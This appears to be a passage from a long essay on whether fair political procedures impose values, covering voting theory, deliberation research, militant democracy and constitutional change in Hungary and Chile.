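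Joseph Chan, who compared the man with close friends to the addict, defends a milder alternative in *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014). He sees no reason for a government to ignore judgements most people share about the good life. He thinks it should promote particular goods, such as strong family ties, one at a time and mostly without coercion, rather than adopt Confucianism as an official doctrine. For example, it might pay people who take time off work to look after elderly parents, and citizens could support the payment without having read Confucius. Patten's objection on behalf of taxpayers who don't share the favoured way of life still applies, but these taxpayers would lose only some money and would still be free to live differently.

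### Do these remedies answer the complaints any better?

Marcuse's and Vermeule's proposals should most worry someone who fears that imposed values may be wrong. Marcuse would silence some of the people most likely to point out a mistake. Under Vermeule's plan, citizens' later gratitude for a law would be poor evidence that it was right, because the law would have helped produce that gratitude. Deneen could fairly say the same about people who approve of liberalism after growing up under it. MacKinnon's test would require judges to look at how women fare under a neutral rule, which can expose errors that the rule conceals. Mouffe would keep dissenters in the argument, but she describes accepting an opponent's view as closer to conversion than to rational persuasion, so she has less reason than Mill did to expect better views to win.

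Openness does help answer the objection that imposing values is disrespectful. A government that states what it values and why gives its opponents something to argue with, while an employer who says only that everyone works the same hours gives a mother very little to argue with. Chan's government could be open in this way and still leave people free to live by different values. Vermeule's would be just as open about its reasons but readier to compel people who were not convinced.

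The evidence about resistance is thin. Asad reports that few people demonstrated against the French headscarf law and that most French Muslims seemed prepared to obey it, some reluctantly. But the effects Fouka found of banning German in American schools appeared when the pupils were adults, so early compliance doesn't show that a policy has worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Adrian Vermeule’s Sixteenth-Century Constitutionalism* doubts that a majority would approve his proposal. If that is right, his officials would have to govern a population that had mostly rejected their programme. Chan's subsidies would give people less to resist, partly because the subsidies would change less.

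The critics are most likely to do harm by making conflict worse. People who think a procedure is fair have a reason to accept losing under it, but they may stop doing so if they come to see the procedure as their opponents' values in disguise. *Debating secularism* reports that Islamists in Turkey cited postmodernist writers against the secular state in the 1980s and 1990s. Secularists can seek power too. According to Asad in The Immanent Frame, Egyptian intellectuals who wanted religion out of politics ended up appealing to the army, which overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013 and violently repressed his supporters.

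Mouffe addresses this danger most directly, since she wants each side to let the other keep competing. But an agreement to keep competing is itself a procedure, and it includes a commitment to liberty and equality. It resembles Patten's neutrality, which also rests on a value that he admits is not neutral. MacKinnon's repairs stay close to liberal procedure as well, because courts and legislatures would make them and could undo them. If a law on parental leave turns out to be a mistake, its opponents can campaign for repeal, whereas under Marcuse's proposal they might already have lost the right to meet.

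## Do the rules of voting and discussion favour some results?

A campaign to repeal a law usually involves a public argument followed by a vote. Fish and Mouffe claimed in general terms that the rules for such processes carry values. Anyone can test this claim precisely for voting by applying several rules to the same ballots and seeing whether the winner changes.

### One electorate, three winners

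In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May set out some properties that a fair voting rule might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains two of them. A rule is anonymous if the result depends on how many people vote each way and not on who they are, so a rule that lets one person decide isn't anonymous. A rule is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that reversing every vote would reverse the result. Requiring two thirds of the votes to change a law isn't neutral, because supporters of the existing law can win with far fewer votes than its opponents need. By this definition, requiring a larger majority on religious questions, as in the repair to Cohen's Sunday worship example, would make a procedure less neutral. There can be good reasons for this, as there are for presuming defendants innocent.

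May proved that when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous and neutral, works for any combination of votes, and responds to voters in the right direction. The last condition means, for example, that if one person changes sides in a tied vote, the side they join wins. This is a strong argument for majority rule, but Goodin and List (2004) note in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that the theorem covers only decisions between two options.

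With three options, several rules are both anonymous and neutral, and they can produce different winners. Suppose 100 citizens are choosing between an official church (A), equal grants for every faith (B), and no public money for any faith (C). Forty prefer A to B to C, 35 prefer C to B to A, and 25 prefer B to C to A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the option with the most first choices wins | A 40, C 35, B 25 | A, the official church |
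| Two-round runoff: the top two options face each other | C beats A by 60 to 40 | C, no public money |
| Pairwise majority: the option that beats each of the others wins | B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 | B, equal grants |

Each of these rules produces a different religious policy, although none of them mentions religion. Plurality counts only first choices, so it helps an option that many people rank first, even if everyone else ranks it last, as 60 of these citizens do with the official church. Pairwise majority helps a compromise that few people rank first and nobody ranks last. Anyone who knew the rankings could therefore choose the policy by choosing the rule. Someone who had to choose the rule before learning the rankings could do this less reliably, but might still know whether their own favourite was a compromise.

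*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a real election with the same pattern. In 2009 Burlington, Vermont, chose its mayor by instant runoff, in which voters rank the candidates and officials repeatedly eliminate whoever has the fewest first choices, transferring those ballots to the next candidate listed. Bob Kiss, a Progressive, won. The Republican, Kurt Wright, would have won under plurality. The Democrat, Andy Montroll, was the Condorcet winner, meaning that he would have beaten each of his rivals in a two-way contest.

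Such disagreements are uncommon. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) examined 1,171 elections and varied how many of each voter's rankings were counted. In 52 of them, or about 4%, the Condorcet winner lost under ranked-choice counting no matter how many rankings were counted. Most of the elections filled several seats, which may make disagreements more likely. Among the 132 single-seat elections, the Condorcet winner lost in four when two rankings were counted, in one when three were counted, and in none when four or more were counted.

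With three candidates, a Condorcet winner can lose an instant runoff only by being eliminated in the first round, since they would beat either rival in the final. This happened to Nick Begich, a Republican, in Alaska's special election for the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2022, which Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the ballots to estimate the results under two other systems. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which people score the candidates and the top two go to a runoff.

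Some reformers hope the right voting rule would favour moderates. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated elections using survey data on American voters and found that pairwise majority methods chose winners much closer to the median voter than instant runoff did. Their simulated voters knew exactly where each candidate stood and ranked all of them. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) changed the model so that many voters ranked only some candidates, as real voters do, and the difference largely disappeared. How much a rule favours moderates therefore depends partly on how people fill in their ballots, which the rule's designer doesn't control.

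The effect of a voting rule also depends on how divided the voters are. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) uses several definitions of the weakest of three candidates. In most of its models, instant runoff had at most a 5% chance of electing the weakest. But in some simulations with extremely polarized electorates, it elected the candidate with the greatest total distance from the voters more than 20% of the time. The choice of rule may therefore matter most where people have the least trust in whoever is choosing it.

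Anonymity is also disputable, because it requires a rule to ignore how much each voter has at stake. Suppose 60 people would each gain slightly from a law that closes shops on Sundays, and 40 people who keep a different Sabbath would each lose three times as much. The law passes under majority rule, although the total loss is twice the total gain. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have shown that weighting each vote by the voter's stake would maximize the total benefit. Such weighting would fit Patten's view that people lose more when they can't act on their religion than when they can't play their favourite sport. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and voters would have good reason to exaggerate them.

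### The power of the agenda

Committees often vote on two options at a time, with the winner going on to face the next. Suppose a committee has three members. One prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. The chair doesn't vote but decides the order:

- If A faces B first, A wins by two votes to one and then loses to C.
- If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.
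- If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B.

The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can get any result without casting a vote. The members could try to prevent this by thinking ahead. If A faces B first, the member who likes A best can see that A would then lose to C, which that member likes least. Voting for B instead would make B the final winner. But a chair who expects this can change the order and still get any of the three options.

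Strategic voting limits the chair more in larger problems. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a theory in which an agenda setter is close to a dictator if everyone votes sincerely, but much weaker if everyone votes strategically. The paper argues that this theory considered only one type of agenda, and that the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, when the other types that Congress and other legislatures use are included.

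*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) began with a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to keep for its members. The researchers belonged to the club and had their own preferences. They concluded that someone can sometimes control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide the range of such cases was.

The committee's preferences form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Todd and Volić found a real cycle in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If Oakland had held a series of two-way votes, the order of those votes would have decided who won.

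When there is a Condorcet winner, however, the order makes no difference as long as people vote sincerely, because that option wins whenever it comes up. Of the 538 American ranked elections that Todd and Volić examined, 536 had a Condorcet winner. Only 74% of 22,309 online polls had one, and these polls usually had far fewer voters. Some of the rest may have been ties rather than cycles, but the difference suggests that an agenda setter has more power over a small committee with a long list of options than over a public election.

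Someone who decides which options reach a vote can have power over the result even where no cycle exists. In the example about religion, equal grants would win any series of two-way votes. If the organizers leave that option off the ballot, citizens voting on the remaining two will reject the official church by 60 to 40 under majority rule, plurality or a runoff. The vote would satisfy all of May's conditions, but the organizers would have excluded the policy that a majority preferred to each of the others.

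### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no rule for combining individuals' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five conditions he proposed. The rule should accept any combination of individual rankings. It should always produce a consistent group ranking, without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. No individual should be able to dictate the group's preferences. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

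Plurality voting violates the independence condition. Suppose the 25 citizens who rank equal grants first move that option to second place, below no public money. Nobody has changed their mind about whether an official church is better than no public money, but the plurality winner changes from the official church, with 40 first choices, to no public money, which now has 60. Pairwise majority voting meets the condition but can produce cycles.

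People have drawn very different lessons from the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political scientist William Riker took it as mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that good social decisions require more information than rankings contain, such as how much each person gains or loses. Ingham (2013) thinks Riker's critic Gerry Mackie greatly overstated the case against Riker's premise. But Ingham also thinks voting paradoxes are more troubling for theories like Riker's, which give ordinary citizens a limited role, than for theories in which citizens decide policy themselves.

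Arrow's result shows less about imposing values than it may seem to. It shows that designers of voting rules must give up at least one attractive property, but not which one. It doesn't show that every voting rule contains a conception of the good, since a condition about irrelevant alternatives isn't a view about how to live. Nor does it show that all rules are equally bad. For example, what theorists call an imposed rule ranks the options in a fixed order no matter how anyone votes. It meets four of the conditions and fails only the one requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences, yet few people would consider it as fair as majority rule.

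Groups can sometimes avoid Arrow's problem. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur if people agree on how to line up the options from left to right and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. Tax rates often fit this description. So do the three religious policies, with equal grants in the middle. But the three voting rules still produced three different results in that example, so even a group with no cycles has to choose a rule, and that choice can determine the result.

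The political scientist Richard McKelvey studied decisions about policies that vary in more than one way, such as budgets that set both taxes and defence spending. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

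Money gives a simple illustration. Three people each have 30, and each votes for any proposal that gives them more than they have now:

| Proposal | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second change | 50 | 0 | 10 | 1 and 3 |
| Third change | 0 | 5 | 15 | 2 and 3 |

After three majority votes, everyone has less than they started with. McKelvey noted that an agenda can lead a group even to an outcome like this, which everyone considers worse than some available alternative.

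McKelvey's theorem shows what can happen under majority voting, not what usually happens. The three people would probably notice where the proposals were heading, and few chairs know every voter's preferences or can propose whatever they like. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, even in McKelvey's kind of model, a group is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. They expected plausible agendas to produce fairly central outcomes. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that votes are usually arbitrary, but it is better evidence against a chair who claims to have no influence because a majority approved every step.

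### Whose way of speaking counts?

Some theorists hope that discussion before a vote will reduce the problems with voting. If discussion helps people agree on what a dispute is mainly about, their preferences may fit the pattern Black described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that surveys of people before and after organized discussions are consistent with this hope. Ingham sees neither good theoretical reasons nor solid evidence for it.

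Two critics argued in the 1990s that discussion has a bias of its own. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders observed that people expect participants to be calm and reasonable and to appeal to the common good. Those who already speak this way tend to be educated and well off, and others are more likely to defer to them. The philosopher Iris Young made a similar argument about the preference for general, unemotional speech. At a hearing on housing standards, for example, a landlord's lawyer may cite the effect of regulation on rents, while a tenant angrily describes a flooded bedroom. Both have three minutes to speak, but listeners who have learned to value calm, general arguments may think only the lawyer has given a reason.

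Both critics wanted to admit more kinds of speech. Sanders proposed testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves everyone. Young proposed including greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. These would help the tenant, but also people who tell stories well, including some who have a bad case. A meeting needs some expectations about how people should speak, and any expectations will suit some people better than others.

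How much this matters depends on why people change their minds. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge a factual question independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. If people could be right about values, this would be a good answer to the complaint that imposed values may be wrong. But if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than those few. *Change for the Better* makes the more general point that deliberation would magnify social inequality if people changed their opinions because of social power or pressure to conform.

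### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how discussion affects people who already agree. They brought together 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Groups from each city separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with one another at the end than at the start.

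This experiment was small and tested only like-minded groups. The results might have been quite different if the researchers had mixed people from Boulder and Colorado Springs. But people often do talk mainly to those who share their views, and the experiment suggests that many such discussions could leave a society further from agreement.

The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed a method called deliberative polling, thinks that well-organized discussion avoids these problems. The organizers of a deliberative poll recruit a random sample of citizens, pay them for their time, and assign them at random to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk with the help of a moderator, and question experts who hold different views. They answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after taking part, and they don't vote or try to reach agreement.

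Combined results are available from 21 of these polls, mostly in Britain and the United States, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They cover 139 issues, with opinions scored from 0 to 1. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 cases:

- The range of opinion narrowed in about 60% of cases, but only slightly on average.
- The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in about 45% of cases, so moderation was a little more common than polarization.
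- The group moved towards the initial views of its men, its richer members or its better-educated members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the comparison.

The average participant's opinion moved by 0.2 on the scale, almost one step on a question with five possible answers. A series of American town halls had similar results. The organizers assigned seats at random, which made it possible to measure how people at the same table influenced one another. The pattern did not fit the theory that small groups polarize.

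These results are good evidence that discussion doesn't have to produce what happened in Colorado. But they don't show which part of the design accounts for the difference, because deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways. For example, every deliberative poll uses moderators, so comparing the polls with one another can't show what moderators contribute.

The results address only part of Sanders and Young's argument. If richer participants had persuaded the others, groups would have moved towards the richer members' opinions, and on average they didn't. Alice Siu also found in 2009 that advantaged and disadvantaged participants in deliberative polls spoke for about the same length of time. But opinion scores can't show whether the group treated the tenant's story as a reason, or whether she left something out because it seemed inappropriate. If the briefing materials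 describe an issue in terms that favour the landlord, both sides may move towards the landlord's view without either appearing to have dominated the other.

Speaking time also depends on how the group will decide. In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported an experiment with five-person groups. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Women often spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. A designer who wants women and men to have an equal voice therefore needs to know how many women will be in the group before choosing the voting rule.

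### Who briefs the participants, and who turns up?

Information can move opinions much further than social pressure did in the deliberative polls. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on an American deliberation in which Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond, which would gain value until the child turned 18, fell from 62% to 21%. The article attributes the drop to Democrats' learning the programme's true cost. Democrats and Republicans also moved closer together on many of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply.

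If the Democrats had underestimated the cost, they were probably better informed by the end. But organizers must choose which facts to emphasize. A briefing that gave more space to how the bonds would change poor children's lives might have been just as accurate but reduced support less. Balanced materials usually present the main positions in an existing debate, so they may not include a view that no party or interest group holds. The organizers of a deliberative poll therefore have something like the power of a committee chair who decides which options reach a vote.

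Random selection makes it harder to pack a meeting with supporters, but organizers can't force anyone to attend. People who accept an invitation tend to be more interested in politics and to hold firmer views. In 2022, Luxembourg's government set up a national citizens' assembly on climate with 60 members and 40 substitutes. About 40% of the participants had a master's degree, compared with about 30% of the population.

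A gap of that size may not matter much. Suppose 70% of people with a master's degree and 50% of everyone else favour a carbon tax. Raising the share of people with master's degrees from 30% to 40% would increase support for the tax from 56% to 58%. Self-selection by opinion would matter far more. If the public is evenly divided and supporters are twice as likely to accept the invitation, they will have two thirds of the seats. Organizers can correct the first problem with quotas for education, but they seldom set quotas for political attitudes. (Whether the rest of the public trusts the result is a separate question.)

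### Is there a neutral setting?

These design choices differ greatly in how often they matter and how large their effects are. Choosing between instant runoff and pairwise majority changes the winner in only a few percent of elections. Reordering a series of two-way votes doesn't change the result if people vote sincerely and there is a Condorcet winner, but it can if there is a cycle. In the 21 deliberative polls, the average opinion on an issue typically moved by about 9% of the scale over the whole event. The 41-point fall in support for child bonds was much larger, but it concerned one proposal and one party's supporters. Leaving a popular option off the ballot could have the largest effect of all, and the results would not show it.

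Neutrality in May's sense rules out, for example, counting one side's votes twice or declaring in advance that a particular option has won. But the definition doesn't identify one of the three rules for choosing a religious policy as the neutral one. Someone could defend plurality because it respects what people want most, or pairwise majority because it avoids results that most people would vote to replace. Both are reasonable arguments about what a vote is for, and they often favour different policies.

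A neutral baseline for discussion is even harder to find. One candidate is the opinions people held beforehand, but those already reflect who they know and what they have read. Defenders of deliberative polling prefer the opinions people would hold after unlimited information and thought. Nobody can observe those opinions, and not everyone would accept them as the standard. The parents in *Mozert* thought that considering every view with an open mind could damage their children's faith, so they would consider a discussion biased even if it worked exactly as Fishkin intended.

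Organizers can still limit how much their own choices affect the result. If voters rank the options, officials can apply several rules to the ballots and publish the results. Where the rules agree, as they usually do, the losers can't blame the choice of rule. A committee with cyclical preferences could draw lots for the order of votes, which would give each option a one-in-three chance of winning and take the decision away from the chair. Separate panels could discuss the same issue using briefings written by opposing sides, which would show how much the conclusions depended on the briefings. Someone must still decide which options people may consider, so a fair procedure also needs a way for outsiders to add one.

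## Can a fair procedure be captured, and can it defend itself?

A fair procedure can be captured because it gives the winners power they can use to change the rules. The people who win a fair election can usually change how the next one works by redrawing districts, appointing judges and deciding who runs public television. A committee chair who sets the order of votes controls one decision, but a party that captures a constitution can influence every later one while debates and elections go on much as before.

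Even a small risk of capture adds up over many elections if a capture can't be undone. Suppose each election carries a 5% chance that the winners will capture the system. If no capture can be reversed, the chance that the system stays open through 20 elections is about 36%. If voters instead have a one-in-four chance of removing the captors at each later election, the system will be open about 83% of the time in the long run. Either halving the chance of capture or doubling the chance of recovery would raise that figure to about 91%. Defenders of a procedure can therefore try to keep dangerous parties out of power or to ensure that voters can remove them.

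### Schmitt and the equal chance

Some states treat any law as legitimate if parliament passes it correctly. In 1932, while the Nazis were gaining votes, the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Legality and Legitimacy* that people who lose a vote in such a state have a reason to obey the winners only if they have an equal chance of winning later and changing the law. A party that plans to abolish that chance would take away that reason, but a state that is neutral about values can't exclude a party because of its aims. Telos Press recounts his warning that Communists or Nazis could enter parliament legally, take power, and "close the door of legality behind them".

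Schmitt also thought that the chance is never quite equal, because holding office brings what he called political premiums. Officeholders interpret vague terms such as "public order" and "emergency". Courts presume that officeholders' orders are lawful, and people usually have to obey an order before they can challenge it. For example, a government that fears defeat can ban an opposition rally as a threat to public order, and the election may be over before a court rules against the ban.

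Schmitt concluded that a constitution's basic commitments need protection even from a majority large enough to amend it. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and defended its dictatorship, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. No state can guarantee everyone an equal chance at power if that includes people who would use it to end that chance for others. It is much less clear who should decide which parties would do this. Schmitt looked to the president to decide, and defended his emergency powers, but in January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor.

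### Kelsen's refusal

Hans Kelsen, a jurist who had helped draft Austria's constitution of 1920, saw the same danger and still opposed excluding anyone. He wrote in 1932 that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy", and that its supporters should stay loyal to their flag "even when the ship is sinking" (recounted in Baume and Ragazzoni 2026, *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*). Kelsen kept this view after 1945, although the Nazis had persecuted him for his Jewish origins.

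Kelsen's main reason was that nobody can prove which political values are correct. If so, nobody is entitled to force their own values on everyone else, and majority rule at least puts the law at odds with as few people as possible. He expected open argument between majority and minority to lead to compromise. He thought the state should forbid force but leave the peaceful expression of opinions alone, though he admitted that it may be hard to distinguish spreading an idea from preparing a coup.

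On this view an election resembles Rawls's lottery more than a trial. But Kelsen also thought that a minority must have "a full opportunity of becoming the majority". A majority that abolishes elections takes this opportunity away from its opponents, from its own members who later change their minds, and from people too young to have voted. So both stopping the majority and letting it go ahead fail to treat everyone's political will equally. Kelsen's principle doesn't show that letting it go ahead is always the smaller failure.

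Baume and Ragazzoni add that some minorities, especially religious or linguistic ones, can never expect to win, so the majority has little reason to compromise with them. In the town with two faiths, the 100 members of faith B could vote in every election and never govern.

The fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, is not a clear test of Kelsen's principle, because the Nazis never won a majority in a free national election. Their best result was 37%. When parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, in March 1933, the police had arrested many Communist deputies and armed stormtroopers surrounded the remaining deputies. The vote formally met the required two-thirds majority. Officials could have resisted at several points without defying a majority of voters. The collapse does fit another of Kelsen's ideas, described in *The Origins of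 the Fragility of Interwar Democracies*, that a democracy becomes an autocracy because the content of its laws changes, not because law disappears.

### Militant democracy and the paradox of tolerance

Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had moved to the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) that democracies had to fight back against fascism. He regarded fascism as a technique for gaining power. Fascists used free speech and seats in parliament to discredit democracy while building private armies, which made democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city". Loewenstein wanted legislatures to counter each device with a law. Belgium's parliament, for example, had just passed a bill to stop members from resigning merely to campaign in the resulting by-elections. He was also willing to suspend basic rights, as governments do in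 wartime.

Loewenstein considered the objection that laws can't suppress an idea. Germany had outlawed socialist organizations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats recovered afterwards. He replied that socialism was an idea and fascism was not. This reply is unconvincing, because he had already listed ideas that fascist movements in many countries shared, such as nationalism and hatred of Marxism.

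His account of Germany also suggests that how well defensive laws work depends on the people who apply them. In 1922 the Weimar Republic passed a law to protect itself, but Bavaria openly defied it and hostile courts weakened it. A 1932 ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months, and some state governments would not enforce it.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for limits on tolerance, which he called the paradox of tolerance, in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates even people who set out to destroy tolerance, they may end it for everyone. Popper thought it unwise to suppress intolerant movements as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check, though people sometimes cite the paradox to justify silencing intolerant opinions. He wanted society to keep the right to use force in case the movements' followers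 refuse to argue and turn to violence. Marcuse would have gone much further and silenced peaceful movements too.

Someone has to apply any limit. Baume and Ragazzoni discuss two recent defenders of Kelsen, Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, who argue that any line between democracy's friends and enemies is partly arbitrary, and that those in power can use it to exclude ordinary rivals. West Germany, for instance, barred people with far-left sympathies from the civil service. Baume and Ragazzoni reply that a democracy can draw the line through its own procedures, as Switzerland did in 2020 when voters extended a law against racism to cover sexual orientation. But that law doesn't remove a party from elections, and a majority that can decide who counts as an enemy of democracy may include its own opponents.

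A government can reduce this risk by choosing milder measures. In January 2024 Germany's Constitutional Court denied public funds and tax breaks to the far-right party Die Heimat, but the party could still stand for election.

Militant democracy also depends on recognizing the threat. Loewenstein was looking for uniforms and private armies. Ginsburg and Huq (2018) warn in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* that democracies now more often die slowly, from "a thousand cuts", and that the old techniques may not work against this.

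### Hungary: two-thirds, twice

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the list vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament. Two thirds of the members could amend the constitution. An older clause required four fifths to approve the rules for preparing a new constitution, which would have given the opposition a say. But two thirds could repeal that clause, and the new majority did so within months. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011 with no opposition party voting for it.

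The government also changed the bodies that might have stopped it. It ended the requirement that parties agree on nominations to the Constitutional Court, increased the number of judges from 11 to 15, and limited the court's power to review budget and tax laws. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges to 62, which forced out many senior ones. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the European Union's highest court found the change unlawful in 2012. The following year Fidesz lifted an age limit so that five Constitutional Court judges it preferred could stay.

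New electoral rules cut parliament to 199 seats and filled more than half of them from single-member districts. They also abolished the second round of voting in those districts, so a divided opposition could no longer unite behind its strongest candidate after the first round. A party that won a district could add nearly all of its winning margin to its national list total, so a win by 20,000 votes to 15,000 added almost 5,000 votes.

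| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats won | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54% | 135 of 199 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

Fidesz won its first two-thirds majority under rules it had not written. In 2014 it no longer won a majority of the vote, but it got exactly the number of seats it needed to keep amending the constitution.

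But the rules favoured whichever party came first, and in April 2026 that was Tisza, a new centre-right party led by Péter Magyar. Fidesz won 39% of the list vote but only 26% of the seats. It had not completely shut out its opponents, as Schmitt warned a ruling party could, since voters removed it peacefully. But this took four elections, and it happened when most of the opposition vote went to one party.

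Tisza then used the same power. In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) gives the vote as 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting. Magyar argued that Sulyok had failed to resist antidemocratic measures, and that voters had given Tisza a mandate to remove him. The amendment also limits members of parliament to 12 years. The limit applies to all parties but hurts Fidesz more, because Tisza is too new to have many long-serving members. Fidesz's parliamentary leader, Gergely Gulyás, will have to leave at the next election.

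Human Rights Watch accepted that the new government had a mandate to repair the damage but criticized its methods. The public had five days to comment on the draft. A new retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges would end the term of the court's president, Péter Polt, much as Fidesz had removed judges in 2011. Parliament could have tried to impeach Sulyok, but the Constitutional Court would have heard the case, and Magyar wanted Polt gone as well. Respecting every existing safeguard would have left Fidesz's appointees in control of them, but by overriding the safeguards Tisza gave the next two-thirds majority another precedent. In August parliament elected András Baka, the only candidate, as Hungary's new president. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) notes that Orbán's reforms had cut short Baka's term as head of the Supreme Court in 2011.

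Tisza has promised a slower process for a new constitution. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) reports that people can comment until 15 January on a bill that sets out the process. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) describes a planned 40-member body that would include the opposition, universities and civil society groups. It would have no power to decide, and the government would write the final text. Magyar said in June that the constitution would go to a referendum, according to RIA Novosti's *Мадьяр рассказал о разработке новой конституции в Венгрии* (2026).

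A group of Hungarian lawyers has suggested a good test for a constitution, which is whether the losers of the next election will also regard it as their own (Illik 2026, *„Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni”*). A referendum can't ensure this, because 53% of voters could approve a text that the other 47% see as their opponents' programme.

### Chile: two drafts, two rejections

Chile separated the power to write a constitution from the power to adopt it. Its current constitution dates from 1980, during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, although later governments amended it heavily. In October 2020, after mass protests, 78% of voters chose to replace it.

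In 2021 Chileans elected a convention of 155 members to write a new constitution. Each article needed a two-thirds vote, which was supposed to force compromise. But the right won only 37 seats, short of the 52 it needed to block an article, so the left and its allies could write the text without it. In September 2022 about 62% of voters rejected the draft.

Chile's parties then designed a more controlled process. They agreed on basic principles in advance and had experts appointed by Congress prepare a first draft. An elected council of 51 could change it with a three-fifths majority. This time the right won 34 seats, three more than it needed to change the draft without the left. About 56% of voters rejected the second text in December 2023.

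In both cases the majority was so large that a supermajority rule failed to protect the minority. The referendum did protect it, because neither set of drafters could adopt its text without voters' approval. Voting in both referendums was compulsory, whereas fewer than half of eligible voters had taken part in electing the first convention, so many of the people who judged the first draft had not voted in the election of its drafters. The results don't prove that either draft resulted from capture, because people also had reasons to vote no that had little to do with who wrote it, such as an unpopular government.

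This protection also kept Pinochet's constitution in force, because majorities rejected both proposed replacements even though a large majority wanted a new constitution. Voters could only accept or reject each text, so whoever wrote the existing constitution had an advantage over later drafters. If Hungary had required a referendum in 2011, Fidesz might have had to bargain. But that requirement would also protect a captured constitution if a later government couldn't win a referendum to replace it.

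### Revision or entrenchment?

The two countries illustrate a dilemma. A temporary majority can capture a procedure that is easy to revise, but one that is hard to revise binds people who never accepted the values of those who wrote it. Raising the threshold for amendment doesn't solve this, because it lets a smaller minority keep an old rule in place and protects whoever captured the rules first.

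Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, entrenches some principles against any majority, however large. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Delegates chosen by the state parliaments drafted the Basic Law under Allied occupation, and Germans never voted on it in a referendum. Article 79(3) therefore locks in values and imposes them on later Germans, in the sense that it denies later Germans a say.

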